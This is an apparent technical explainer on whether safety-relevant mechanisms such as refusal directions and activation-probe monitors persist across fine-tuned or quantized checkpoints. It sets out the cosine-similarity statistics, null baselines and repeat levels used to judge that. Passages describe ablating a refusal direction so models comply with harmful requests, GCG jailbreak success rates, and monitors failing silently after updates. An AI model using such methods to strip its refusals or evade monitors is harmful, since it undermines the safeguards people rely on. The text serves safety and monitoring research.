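# Testing whether a safety-relevant mechanism persists across model checkpoints

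## What it means for a mechanism to persist, and the two ways a claim can be wrong

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, using billions of numbers called weights. Developers keep changing the weights after the first training run. They fine-tune the model on new examples, reward some answers over others, or compress the weights so that the model needs less computing power. Each saved version of the weights is a checkpoint, and whatever turns one checkpoint into another is an update. Research on the inside of a model usually examines a single checkpoint. For example, a researcher might find an internal signal that precedes a refusal, and a company might build a monitor on it and later switch to a different checkpoint. The mechanism persists if what the researcher found is still present in the new checkpoint.

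In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One classifier had to detect personal data in texts. On the original checkpoints, it reached an AUC of about 0.855. (AUC is the chance that a random text with personal data scores higher than a random text without; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Duan then fine-tuned the models and measured again without changing the classifier. Under three different updates, the AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15.

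The fine-tuned models still separated the two kinds of text, but they encoded the distinction differently, so the old classifier scored worse on them. Duan fitted a linear map from the new checkpoints' activity to the old, using pairs of readings and no labels. With this map applied, the unchanged classifier's scores recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the scores worse, so fitting alone does not explain the recovery. Whether the mechanism persisted depends on whether it is defined as the distinction itself or as the encoding that the old classifier reads.

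### What researchers find inside a checkpoint

Most current language models are transformers, which process text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector of d numbers through the stack. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer takes input from the vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. For example, if an early layer adds a vector that marks "bank" as belonging to a sentence about rivers, a later layer can use that information. The values in the stream on a given input are the model's activations.

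A direction is a unit vector in this d-dimensional space that stands for a concept or controls a behaviour. The common recipe for finding one is difference-in-means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), r̂ = r / ‖r‖

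They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that worked best on 32 further prompts of each kind. Suppose the stream held three numbers instead of thousands, with a harmful mean of (4, 5, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1, 1). Then r is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and the direction r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Ablation removes a direction from the activations to see what depends on it:

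x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

In the toy example, the activation (5, 5, 2) has a component of 7 along r̂, and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has none. Steering instead adds the vector, x′ = x + r, so (1, 2, 2) becomes (4, 6, 2). When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the models complied with harmful requests they normally refuse. When they added the direction, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

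A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers in the stream without changing them. It usually takes a weighted sum of those numbers and applies a threshold. Duan's privacy classifier is a probe. A probe can be applied unchanged to a later checkpoint, which makes it a frozen probe, or retrained on that checkpoint, which makes it a refitted probe. Researchers first used probing to find out what information a network holds and where, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they have since turned it into a safety monitor.

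Intervening on a feature supports stronger claims than reading it from the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), grades claims about a feature on one scale, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation. A working probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while a claim near the top needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. For example, a probe might accurately detect that a prompt is in French at a layer after which nothing in the model uses that fact. The same scale applies to claims of persistence, so "the probe still works" is a weaker claim than "ablating the direction still stops refusals".

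A circuit is the set of attention heads (the units that move information from one token to another), neurons and connections that together carry out a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the standard example of a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives the drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and the circuit consists of the parts of the model that produce that name.

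Activation patching is one way to find a mechanism's parts. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves one part's output from one run, inserts it into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a second sentence has Mary give the drink, so that the right continuation is "John". If inserting a single head's output from this sentence into the run on the original changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", that head carries information about who is giving. When a researcher does this between two checkpoints instead of two sentences, the operation is a transplant.

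### Why parent and child share a coordinate frame

The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) means something only relative to a set of axes, and a transformer's axes are largely arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour as it was. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the argument out. Let the rows of X be the activations entering a layer, one row per token. The layer computes

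X_next = X + F(Norm(X))

where Norm rescales each row to a standard size, once the learned scaling factors have gone into the neighbouring weights. Now choose any rotation G and replace X by XG. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so Norm(XG) = Norm(X)G. Multiply every matrix that takes input from the stream by the inverse of G, and each layer receives exactly what it received before. Multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by G, and each output lands in the rotated coordinates:

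X′_next = (X + F(Norm(X)))G = X_next G

The same holds at every later layer, up to the output. The two models have different weights but give the same answer to every text.

Some rotation turns the toy model's refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), into (0, 0, 1), which is then the refusal direction in the rotated copy. The cosine similarity between two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For these two directions it is 0, so comparing them directly shows no similarity even though the mechanism is identical by construction.

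Two models that start from different random weights are related in roughly this way, because nothing in training pushes them towards the same axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, and could not distinguish the fitted rotations from random ones. Comparing such models requires aligning their axes first.

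Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so the parent and child begin with the same coordinate frame. Every matrix already fits that frame, so the frame could rotate as a whole only if all the matrices rotated together, which would not improve the training objective. The changes also tend to be small. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuned models as staying in the same low-loss region of weight space as their parent, while runs from random starting weights end up in disconnected regions. Position 700 of the child's residual stream therefore means roughly what it meant in the parent's, and the cosine between a direction in the parent and one in the child is meaningful. Quantization, which stores the same weights with fewer bits, keeps the frame for the same reason.

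Checkpoints still share a coordinate frame only to a degree. McCann also compared the step 3,000 checkpoint of a single pretraining run with the final one, at step 143,000. The rotation fitted between them was about half as far from "no rotation" as the rotations between separately trained models. Checkpoints with a common ancestor may therefore not share coordinates if enough training separates them, and Duan's privacy probe got worse after much less training than that.

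Trained transformers do, however, have a few coordinates with unusually large values, which would not happen if the axes were purely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute these values to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. They also rotated a finished model and found that its prediction error barely changed. The special axes seem to be a by-product of training that the computation does not need, so they offer little help in matching one model to another.

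### False stability and false change

A claim about persistence can fail in two directions. Someone may declare a changed mechanism stable, or a stable mechanism changed.

False stability leaves people trusting a control that no longer works. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe this problem in a probe that screens prompts. The deployer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then the underlying model changes. If the scores drift down, the guardrail becomes more permissive than intended, and if they drift up, it blocks more ordinary users. Either way, the deployer still believes the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts. An audit can fail in the same way if auditors rely on an analysis of one checkpoint's refusal circuit to assess a successor that refuses through a different mechanism, or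 that no longer refuses in the cases that matter.

Wrongly concluding that a mechanism has changed also does harm, although it looks like the cautious mistake. A team discards a working monitor and must train another, which takes new labelled examples. These are scarce for deception, because someone has to establish when the model was actually deceiving. The replacement may also rely on an accidental pattern in the new examples and perform worse than the original. If there are enough false alarms, staff stop acting on alarms. In research, a report that fine-tuning destroyed a safeguard can lead people to rebuild a mechanism that was still present in slightly different coordinates.

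For a monitor against serious misuse, false stability is usually the worse error, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that nothing has changed. Ordinary significance testing instead puts the burden on whoever claims a change, because it assumes no difference until there is enough evidence against that assumption.

### "Unrelated" and "unchanged"

Suppose a researcher measures the refusal direction in a parent model and in its fine-tuned child, and the cosine between the two is 0.30. The researcher can compare that number with what two hypotheses predict. Under the first, "unrelated", the two directions are no more related than two random ones. Under the second, "unchanged", both checkpoints have the same underlying direction, and the two estimates differ only because of measurement error. There is always some error because a difference-in-means direction is computed from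 a finite set of prompts, and another 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts would give a slightly different vector on the same checkpoint.

If the parent and child directions are unrelated, their expected cosine is 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.30 is 19 standard deviations above zero, so the directions are clearly related. But they are still more than 70 degrees apart, and only 9% (0.30²) of the child direction's squared length lies along the parent's, so it would be odd to call the direction preserved.

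The reference point for "unchanged" is the repeat level, the similarity between two independent measurements of a mechanism that has not changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that two measurements on one checkpoint typically agree at 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A parent–child cosine of 0.90 is then 58 standard deviations above chance and 16 below the repeat level. We can reject both "unrelated" and "unchanged", because the directions are closely related but something has changed. A researcher who tests only against "unrelated" will report the 0.90 as a success and risk claiming false stability. Expecting a cosine of exactly 1 leads to the opposite error, since even two measurements of the same checkpoint would then count as a change.

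A cosine of 0.975 would be within the noise, but even that would not prove that the direction stayed the same. With few prompts, the measurements can be noisy enough to hide a real change, so a weaker study is more likely to find "no significant difference". Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, recommends reporting such a result as "no detected movement" and keeping the word "preservation" for studies that run an equivalence test. In that test, the researcher decides in advance the largest change that would not matter, for example a loss of 0.05 in cosine beyond measurement noise, and claims stability only if the whole plausible range of change lies inside that margin. A range of 0 to 0.03 would pass, but a range of 0 to 0.20 would not, even though it also includes zero change.

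### Five views of "the same mechanism"

Better statistics cannot settle what to compare. Sun and Toneva observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation of a model. They also note that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, and that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions. Researchers have therefore approached the question in five ways.

On the strictest view, the mechanism is a direction, and it persists if the child's vector points the same way as the parent's. A more lenient view takes the mechanism to be a direction or a subspace (the span of several directions) and accepts any match that a fitted rotation or linear map can produce. A third view treats the mechanism as a learned feature, an entry in a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and asks whether one entry serves both checkpoints. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*,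 by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, takes a similar approach to following features through fine-tuning. People who work on circuits ask whether the same components still perform the computation. On the causal view, the mechanism is whatever plays a given part in producing the behaviour, so a piece of the parent transplanted into the child should have the same effect there as in the parent.

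In the case of Duan's privacy probe, the mechanism changed if persistence requires the old direction, but it persisted if a linear map is allowed. On the causal view, the question is still open, because the probe shows that the distinction is present in the activations but doesn't yet show whether the model uses it.

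## Same direction: what cosine similarity looks like by chance

On the strictest view, a mechanism is a direction, and the angle between the parent's vector and the child's measures how much an update changed it. This view is the easiest to test because parent and child start out with the same coordinate frame, so the test needs only a direction from each checkpoint and their dot product. Arditi and colleagues switched refusal off and on with one vector, which is good evidence that single directions control behaviour.

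If refusal is a direction, the original model's refusal vector should still work in the fine-tuned model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tests this on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat after fine-tuning on medical data. GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to a harmful request, succeeded against the fine-tuned model 31% of the time. Building the original model's refusal direction into the weights of one layer reduced this to 4%.

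Behaviour should also depend on the angle. Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) steered Alibaba's Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They made 320 variants of their steering vector by randomly flipping the signs of the examples used to build it, and scaled the variants so that they all disturbed the model's ordinary output equally. The closer a variant's direction was to the original vector's, the stronger its effect on sycophancy (rank correlation 0.94).

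Angle and behaviour also change together under further training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by 54.4 degrees on average (a cosine of about 0.58). Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With a defence applied during training, the direction turned by only 20.4 degrees (a cosine of about 0.94), and most of the lost probability came back. The two training methods differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the rotation caused the loss of refusals.

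The angle also doesn't show whether harmful prompts still push activations along the refusal direction. If they no longer do, a child checkpoint can stop refusing even though the direction is unchanged. *RefusalGuard* (2026) therefore measures how strongly harmful prompts activate the refusal geometry as well as how far the geometry has rotated. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) records the length of the difference-in-means vector at each checkpoint, its cosine with the original, and how much refusal depends on it under ablation. These additions are compatible with the direction view, but the cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what cosine two unrelated directions would have.

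### Two random unit vectors

Suppose the child's direction is independent of the parent's and equally likely to point anywhere. The cosine z depends only on the angle between them, so we can rotate the axes until the parent's direction lies along the first one. Then z is the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

The points with first coordinate z form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − z²). Its surface has d − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−2)/2). A thin band of the big sphere between z and z + dz is a little wider than dz because the surface slopes, which adds a factor of (1 − z²)^(−1/2). Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine:

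f(z) ∝ (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), for z between −1 and 1

Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, derive the same curve another way, as a stretched beta distribution. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine is equally likely and 5% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.9. With thousands of dimensions, almost all random pairs are nearly perpendicular.

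The curve is symmetric, so its mean is 0. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The variance of the cosine is therefore 1/d and its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 1/64 or 0.0156 for d = 4,096. For a cosine z near 0, the density is roughly proportional to e^(−dz²/2), a normal curve, so about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of 0, or ±0.047.

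Many researchers use this as their chance level. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compares steering vectors found in text with those found in images for the same concept, in models that generate both. In one model, the two happy–sad vectors had a cosine of 0.47, against a random baseline of ±0.03. Across models and concepts, steering from one medium to the other tended to work better when the cosine was higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.38.

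Vectors can easily beat this baseline even when steering with them doesn't change the model's behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors extracted from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, at least 15 standard deviations above zero, yet steering had no effect on the model's behaviour.

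### Uneven activations and effective dimension

The random baseline assumes that all directions in the residual stream are equally likely. Real activations are anisotropic: they vary much more along some directions than others and often cluster on one side of the origin. Two vectors computed from such activations tend to share the dominant directions, regardless of which concepts they represent.

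Take the uneven spread first. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes, and its trace, tr(S), is their sum. Draw two independent vectors a and b with mean zero and this covariance. Along those axes, their dot product is the sum of the terms aᵢbᵢ, and each term has mean 0 and variance λᵢ². The squared length of each vector is about tr(S). Dividing by the lengths gives

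Var(cos) ≈ Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = tr(S²) / tr(S)²

Smith and colleagues derived this formula to compare how drugs change cells. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the predicted and observed variances correlated at 0.9995. The formula treats all vectors as having nearly the same length, so it becomes unreliable when one eigenvalue makes up much of the total.

When all the eigenvalues are equal, the formula gives 1/d again. Otherwise the variance is larger. The inverse of the variance, tr(S)² / tr(S²), is called the effective dimension, and it is the number of equally important dimensions that would produce the same spread of cosines. Suppose d is 4,096, ten dimensions share 35% of the variance, and the other 4,086 share the rest equally. The effective dimension is about 80, and the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.11 instead of 0.0156. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore fewer than two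 standard deviations above zero with this spread of variance, compared with 13 on the random baseline.

For a particular parent direction r̂, a more exact estimate is that the cosine between r̂ and a random vector with covariance S has a variance of about r̂ᵀSr̂ / tr(S), the share of the total variance that lies along r̂. If the refusal direction lies along an axis with 4% of the variance, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.2. The appropriate threshold can therefore differ considerably between two directions in the same checkpoint.

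Luo and colleagues' measurements suggest that steering vectors lie mostly in the dominant dimensions. They drew 320 random vectors from the eight dimensions along which Qwen3-14B's activations vary most, and the cosines between these and the real steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.338, compared with 0.014 for fully random vectors. If the steering vector lay entirely within the eight dimensions, the standard deviation would be 1/√8, or 0.354, so about nine tenths of the vector's squared length must lie there. Any other vector that lies mostly in those dimensions could easily have a cosine of 0.5 with it by chance.

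Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the problem in principle. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), the cosines between whitened embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to pieces of text) followed the 1/d rule closely. But whitening also enlarges dimensions that contain mostly noise, and Smith and colleagues point out that adding pure noise narrows the chance distribution without making real matches easier to detect. For this reason, keeping the ordinary cosine and calculating the right chance level for it is usually better.

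### A shared mean

Activations that cluster on one side of the origin cause a different problem. If two vectors come from a cloud with mean μ, they both contain μ, and their expected cosine is no longer zero:

E(cos) ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(S))

If the mean accounts for three quarters of the typical squared length, two unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.75. Zeng and colleagues measured about the same value for random activations of the same kind in the middle layers of one of their models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) found averages between 0.74 and 0.98 for random pairs of programs across every layer of three models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reported the highest of these figures, a baseline cosine of 0.988 for emotionally neutral sentences in Google's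 Gemma-3. Opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, did not have a negative cosine in any of that study's models.

Anisotropy was already well known. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in older language, speech and vision models, including models that read single characters, and argued that the attention mechanism produces it. In many of those models, but not all, layers with a larger shared mean also had higher average cosines. Subtracting the mean is therefore a sensible first step, but it may not remove all of the anisotropy.

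A difference-in-means direction already excludes anything common to the harmful and harmless averages, because the subtraction cancels it. Zeng and colleagues note that centring the activations leaves their steering vectors unchanged for the same reason. Comparing average activations without subtracting a baseline leaves the common component in.

However, a shared component can come back if two directions use the same baseline prompts. Say a researcher measures concept A and concept B against one set of neutral prompts. Let a, b and n be the three average activations, measured from the overall mean, and suppose that they are unrelated and have the same length s. The dot products between different averages are then close to zero, so

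(a − n)·(b − n) ≈ n·n = s²

Each difference has a squared length of 2s², so the cosine is about 0.5 even though the concepts are unrelated. Reusing the refusal direction's harmless prompts for a control direction inflates their cosine in the same way, so the control needs its own baseline.

### Searching for the best match

The chance levels so far apply to one comparison. A researcher who looks through many candidates and reports the most similar one needs a higher bar. For random vectors, the chance that a cosine exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2), so among N independent candidates about N·e^(−dt²/2) exceed t. The best candidate lies near the point where this number drops to 1:

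t ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

Suppose someone compares the parent's refusal direction with every entry of a learned dictionary of 131,072 features, for d = 4,096. The approximation gives a best match of about 0.076 by chance, though the typical maximum is nearer 0.07. In a single comparison, 0.076 would be almost five standard deviations above zero and would look like overwhelming evidence of a relation.

Uneven activations make the effect of searching through many candidates much worse. If the candidates behave as though they had only 80 dimensions, the best of 131,072 reaches a cosine similarity of nearly 0.5 by chance. A dictionary's features may be spread more evenly than that, but the researcher would have to check.

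A smaller search raises the best chance match less. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety* notes that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position where the recipe finds the refusal direction, which is a good reason to search several of each. Searching 32 layers and five positions gives 160 candidates, and the best random match among them has a cosine similarity of about 0.05. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower.

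Choosing the child's vector because it resembles the parent's inflates the cosine. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the vector whose ablation stops the most refusals, since that criterion doesn't use the parent's direction. If a search by similarity is unavoidable, the researcher can correct for the inflation by repeating the whole search with random or control directions in place of the parent's and recording the best cosine each time. The real cosine then has to exceed those maxima.

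### Three chance levels, from weak to strict

The parent–child cosine of 0.30 at d = 4,096 is far higher than we would expect between random unit vectors. This shows that the two directions are not distributed independently and uniformly across the space, but they may still have nothing in common except that both lie in the dominant dimensions.

The second null uses random vectors with the same covariance, S, as the activations. A researcher can draw them without estimating S by randomly splitting prompts of a single kind into two groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The covariance of these differences is proportional to S, which is enough because cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution of cosines to compare with the observed one.

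Reading a threshold from that distribution is safer than counting standard deviations. *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (Player, 2025) found that cosines between sentence embeddings have a long right tail that a normal curve misses. With an effective dimension of 80, the cosine of 0.30 is 2.7 standard deviations above zero, but it is only 1.5 above if 4% of the variance lies along the parent's direction. Rejecting the covariance-matched null shows that the directions agree more than we would expect from the covariance of the activations alone.

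The prompts for this null should not include the contrast under test. Luo and colleagues' sign-flipped vectors were built from examples that did. Each vector is the average of 128 differences between an activation with the behaviour and one without, with the signs flipped at random. The flipping should cancel the behaviour, but if most of the differences lie along one line, their average tends to lie along that line whatever the signs. A quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real steering vector. Adding examples doesn't automatically reduce this overlap, because the average gets shorter in every direction at the same rate. The real vector failed its test against the flipped ones because four of the 320 had a stronger effect than it did. Those four were close to copies of the real vector, with cosines above 0.80.

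The strictest null uses directions for unrelated concepts, extracted in the same way. For a test of refusal, these could come from contrasts such as French against English or past tense against present tense. Each uses the same number of prompts, layer and token position as the refusal direction, and has its own baseline. The null distribution consists of the cosines between these control directions in the child and the refusal direction in the parent. It includes similarity due to the extraction method or the prompts, which a covariance matrix cannot show.

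*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a similarity in search models. It compares the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages with the direction from human-written to AI-written ones. On most datasets, their cosine similarity exceeded three standard deviations of the random baseline, even though the two labels seem unrelated. A possible explanation is that relevant passages and AI-written passages both tend to be more predictable. Harmful and harmless prompts could also differ in style, for example in length or tone, and part of a "refusal" direction would then reflect that difference.

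Directions for related concepts can be even more similar. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) extracted emotion directions from the speech model Moshi. Across different speakers, two measurements of the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65, while the angry and surprise directions had a cosine of 0.60. For happy, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. The cosine between two measurements of the sad direction, however, was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sad and its nearest neighbour.

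Kuli measured all four emotions against neutral speech. This shared baseline may have raised some of these cosines, but it cannot explain why sad differed from the other three. The steering results showed the same pattern. Pushing Moshi towards anger or surprise mostly made it sound happy, while pushing it towards sadness worked. Angry, happy and surprise are too closely related to serve as an unrelated-concept null, but they show that a cosine of 0.60, about 38 standard deviations above zero on the random baseline, can fail to distinguish one emotion from another.

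Rejecting the unrelated-concept null is evidence that the child's direction has a specific connection to the parent's refusal direction. Whether the direction is unchanged is a separate question, which depends on the repeat level. The null is easier to reject when the controls are very distant concepts and harder when they are closely related to refusal. Reporting both kinds of control is more informative, because a parent–child cosine of 0.30 might be well above the cosines for French and English but below the cosine for rudeness or medical topics.

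## Same direction: how closely two measurements of an unchanged direction agree

The repeat level is how closely two measurements of an unchanged direction agree, and researchers use it to judge whether a direction has changed. It varies between studies, so a cosine of 0.98 could indicate no change in a small study and a clear change in a large one. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney calls this level the noise floor, derives a formula for it, and criticises studies of compressed models for reporting cosines without it.

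### A formula for the repeat level

Suppose a researcher runs n harmful and n harmless prompts. Within each class, the activations scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The true difference between the class means is a vector r of length δ, and ρ = δ/σ is the class separation in standard deviations.

Now split the prompts into two halves, with n/2 of each class in each half. An average over n/2 activations has variance 2σ²/n per coordinate. Subtracting one class average from the other adds their variances, so each half's estimate of r has an error with variance 4σ²/n per coordinate. Call the two estimates r + e₁ and r + e₂. The errors come from different prompts, so on average their dot product is zero, as is the dot product of r with either error. That leaves

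E[(r + e₁)·(r + e₂)] = δ²

The squared length of each estimate, however, includes its own error, summed over all d coordinates:

E‖r + e₁‖² = δ² + 4dσ²/n

Dividing the first by the second gives the expected cosine:

E(cos) ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Varshney simulated eleven combinations of n, d and ρ, and the formula was never off by more than 0.0015.

If d = 4,096, n = 256 and ρ = 16, then κ is 16 and the estimates from the two halves have a cosine of 0.80, although they measure the same direction in the same model. Two independent samples of the full size have half the error variance, so 4/κ becomes 2/κ and the cosine rises to 0.89. An update that changed nothing should therefore give a parent–child cosine of 0.89. Raising this repeat level to 0.99 would require about 3,200 prompts per class.

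### Which published cosines clear the repeat level

Varshney measured ρ for refusal at six layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (d = 1,536), using 256 prompts per class. ρ was between 33 and 61, so directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed at 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.0008 of the formula. These figures are for samples of 128 prompts per class, though Varshney describes them as the agreement between two independent runs. Two independent runs with 256 prompts per class each would agree at about 0.989 to 0.997.

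The separation also depends on the prompts, so using ρ from another study is risky. Some of Varshney's harmless prompts originally asked the model to summarise a missing passage. Fixing them lowered ρ from 40.9 to 34.3 at one early layer and raised it from 54.9 to 59.0 at a late one.

Varshney's main target is a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision model and its quantized copy. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports it for Llama models of width 4,096. Varshney had no ρ for those models and extrapolated in two ways. If ρ stays at 61, the level for halves is 0.992 at n = 512 and just under 0.996 at n = 1,024, so the published cosine is only slightly higher. If the separation per coordinate stays the same instead, ρ rises to 100 and the level exceeds 0.996 at n = 512.

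Varshney concludes that the 0.996 can't be interpreted because its n is unreported, but Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 prompts per class to find refusal directions. For two independent samples of that size, the formula predicts agreement of 0.983 or 0.994, depending on the extrapolation, and 0.996 is higher than both. This is still weak evidence that the direction was preserved, because Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompts on both versions of the model, so the samples were not independent.

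### Split-half reliability

A researcher can also measure the repeat level directly, without knowing ρ. The procedure is to split the prompts at random, compute a direction from each half, take the cosine, and average over many splits. The result, r, describes half-sized samples. A correction that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, for psychological tests, converts it to the full size:

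R = 2r / (1 + r)

In the worked example, 0.80 becomes 0.89, which matches the formula.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured how closely repeated measurements of a refusal direction agree for many kinds of refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They drew repeated samples of 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 that it answered. Within a category, such as requests for help with crimes, directions from different samples had average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990. Cosines between directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

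Neuroscientists use the same method to estimate how well any model could predict noisy brain recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, show that it overestimates this limit when the repeats share noise and underestimates it when the signal differs between repeats. Both problems probably affect Joad and colleagues' figures. Their hate-speech set has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14, which inflates the agreement. The second problem probably explains why a dataset that mixes five kinds of request had the lowest agreement, 0.956, although each kind alone reached at least 0.975. Random samples from the mixture contain different proportions of each kind, so keeping the proportions fixed would help.

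The source of the prompts matters even more. Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions from their large prompt pool with one from a separate benchmark in the same model, and the cosine averaged 0.70. If researchers measure the parent with one dataset and the child with another, they could mistake a difference between datasets for a change in the model.

Other concepts can have far lower repeat levels. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split pleased and annoyed messages into two halves and extracted a direction from each half in four models. They kept all messages on one topic in the same half so that the halves wouldn't share that topic's peculiarities. The two directions agreed at 0.74 to 0.87 in English, but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Even where agreement was 0.10, a probe classified 62.5%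 of the Yoruba messages correctly, so a working probe doesn't guarantee a repeatable direction.

### Errors shared through common prompts

Researchers usually run the same prompts on both checkpoints, so the two measured directions share sampling errors. If the harmful prompts happen to include many about chemistry, for example, both directions will tilt towards chemistry, and the cosine will rise for a reason unrelated to the mechanism.

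Let c be the cosine between the true directions and R the repeat level for independent samples. If the errors are identical on both checkpoints and the separations are equal, the dot product gains the full squared length of the error, and

E(cos) ≈ cR + (1 − R)

Suppose an update turned the direction in the worked example by 26 degrees, so that c = 0.90. With R = 0.89, shared prompts and identical errors, the observed cosine would be about 0.91. That is clearly lower than the cosine of 1 that an unchanged direction would give under the same conditions. A researcher who compared 0.91 with 0.89 instead would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

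Real errors are only partly shared. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that using the same sentences on two different models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, raised their measured agreement by 0.035. The effect should be larger between a parent and its child because they respond to each prompt more similarly.

### The quantization experiments

Shared prompts also complicated Varshney's own experiments, which simulated storing Qwen's weights in 8 or 4 bits. This quantization changes each prompt's activation. The part of the change that is the same for every prompt cancels in a difference-in-means direction, but the part that varies between prompts adds an error that the original model doesn't have. The right reference value for an unchanged direction therefore lies between the split-half level and 1, but Varshney could not determine where.

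Varshney chose the lower end as a cautious reference and measured it inside each quantized model, with 200 random splits of 89 prompts per class. A direction counted as rotated if its cosine with the original was more than two standard deviations below this level.

| Weights | Cosine with the original | Split-half level in the quantized model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
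| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Rotated |

The 4-bit direction had turned by about 15 degrees. Extra noise doesn't explain this, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost as well in the 4-bit model as in the original (0.9825). This agreement was also a lenient reference, since it came from half-sized samples, while the cosines between models used all 89 prompts per class. Correcting for sample size raises the 4-bit reference to 0.990, which strengthens the case for a rotation. Because the uncorrected reference is lenient, the test would miss any rotation that leaves the cosine above about 0.97, so the conclusion about the 8-bit model rests more on its cosine of 0.9999 than on the test. Claiming that the 8-bit direction was preserved would require an equivalence test.

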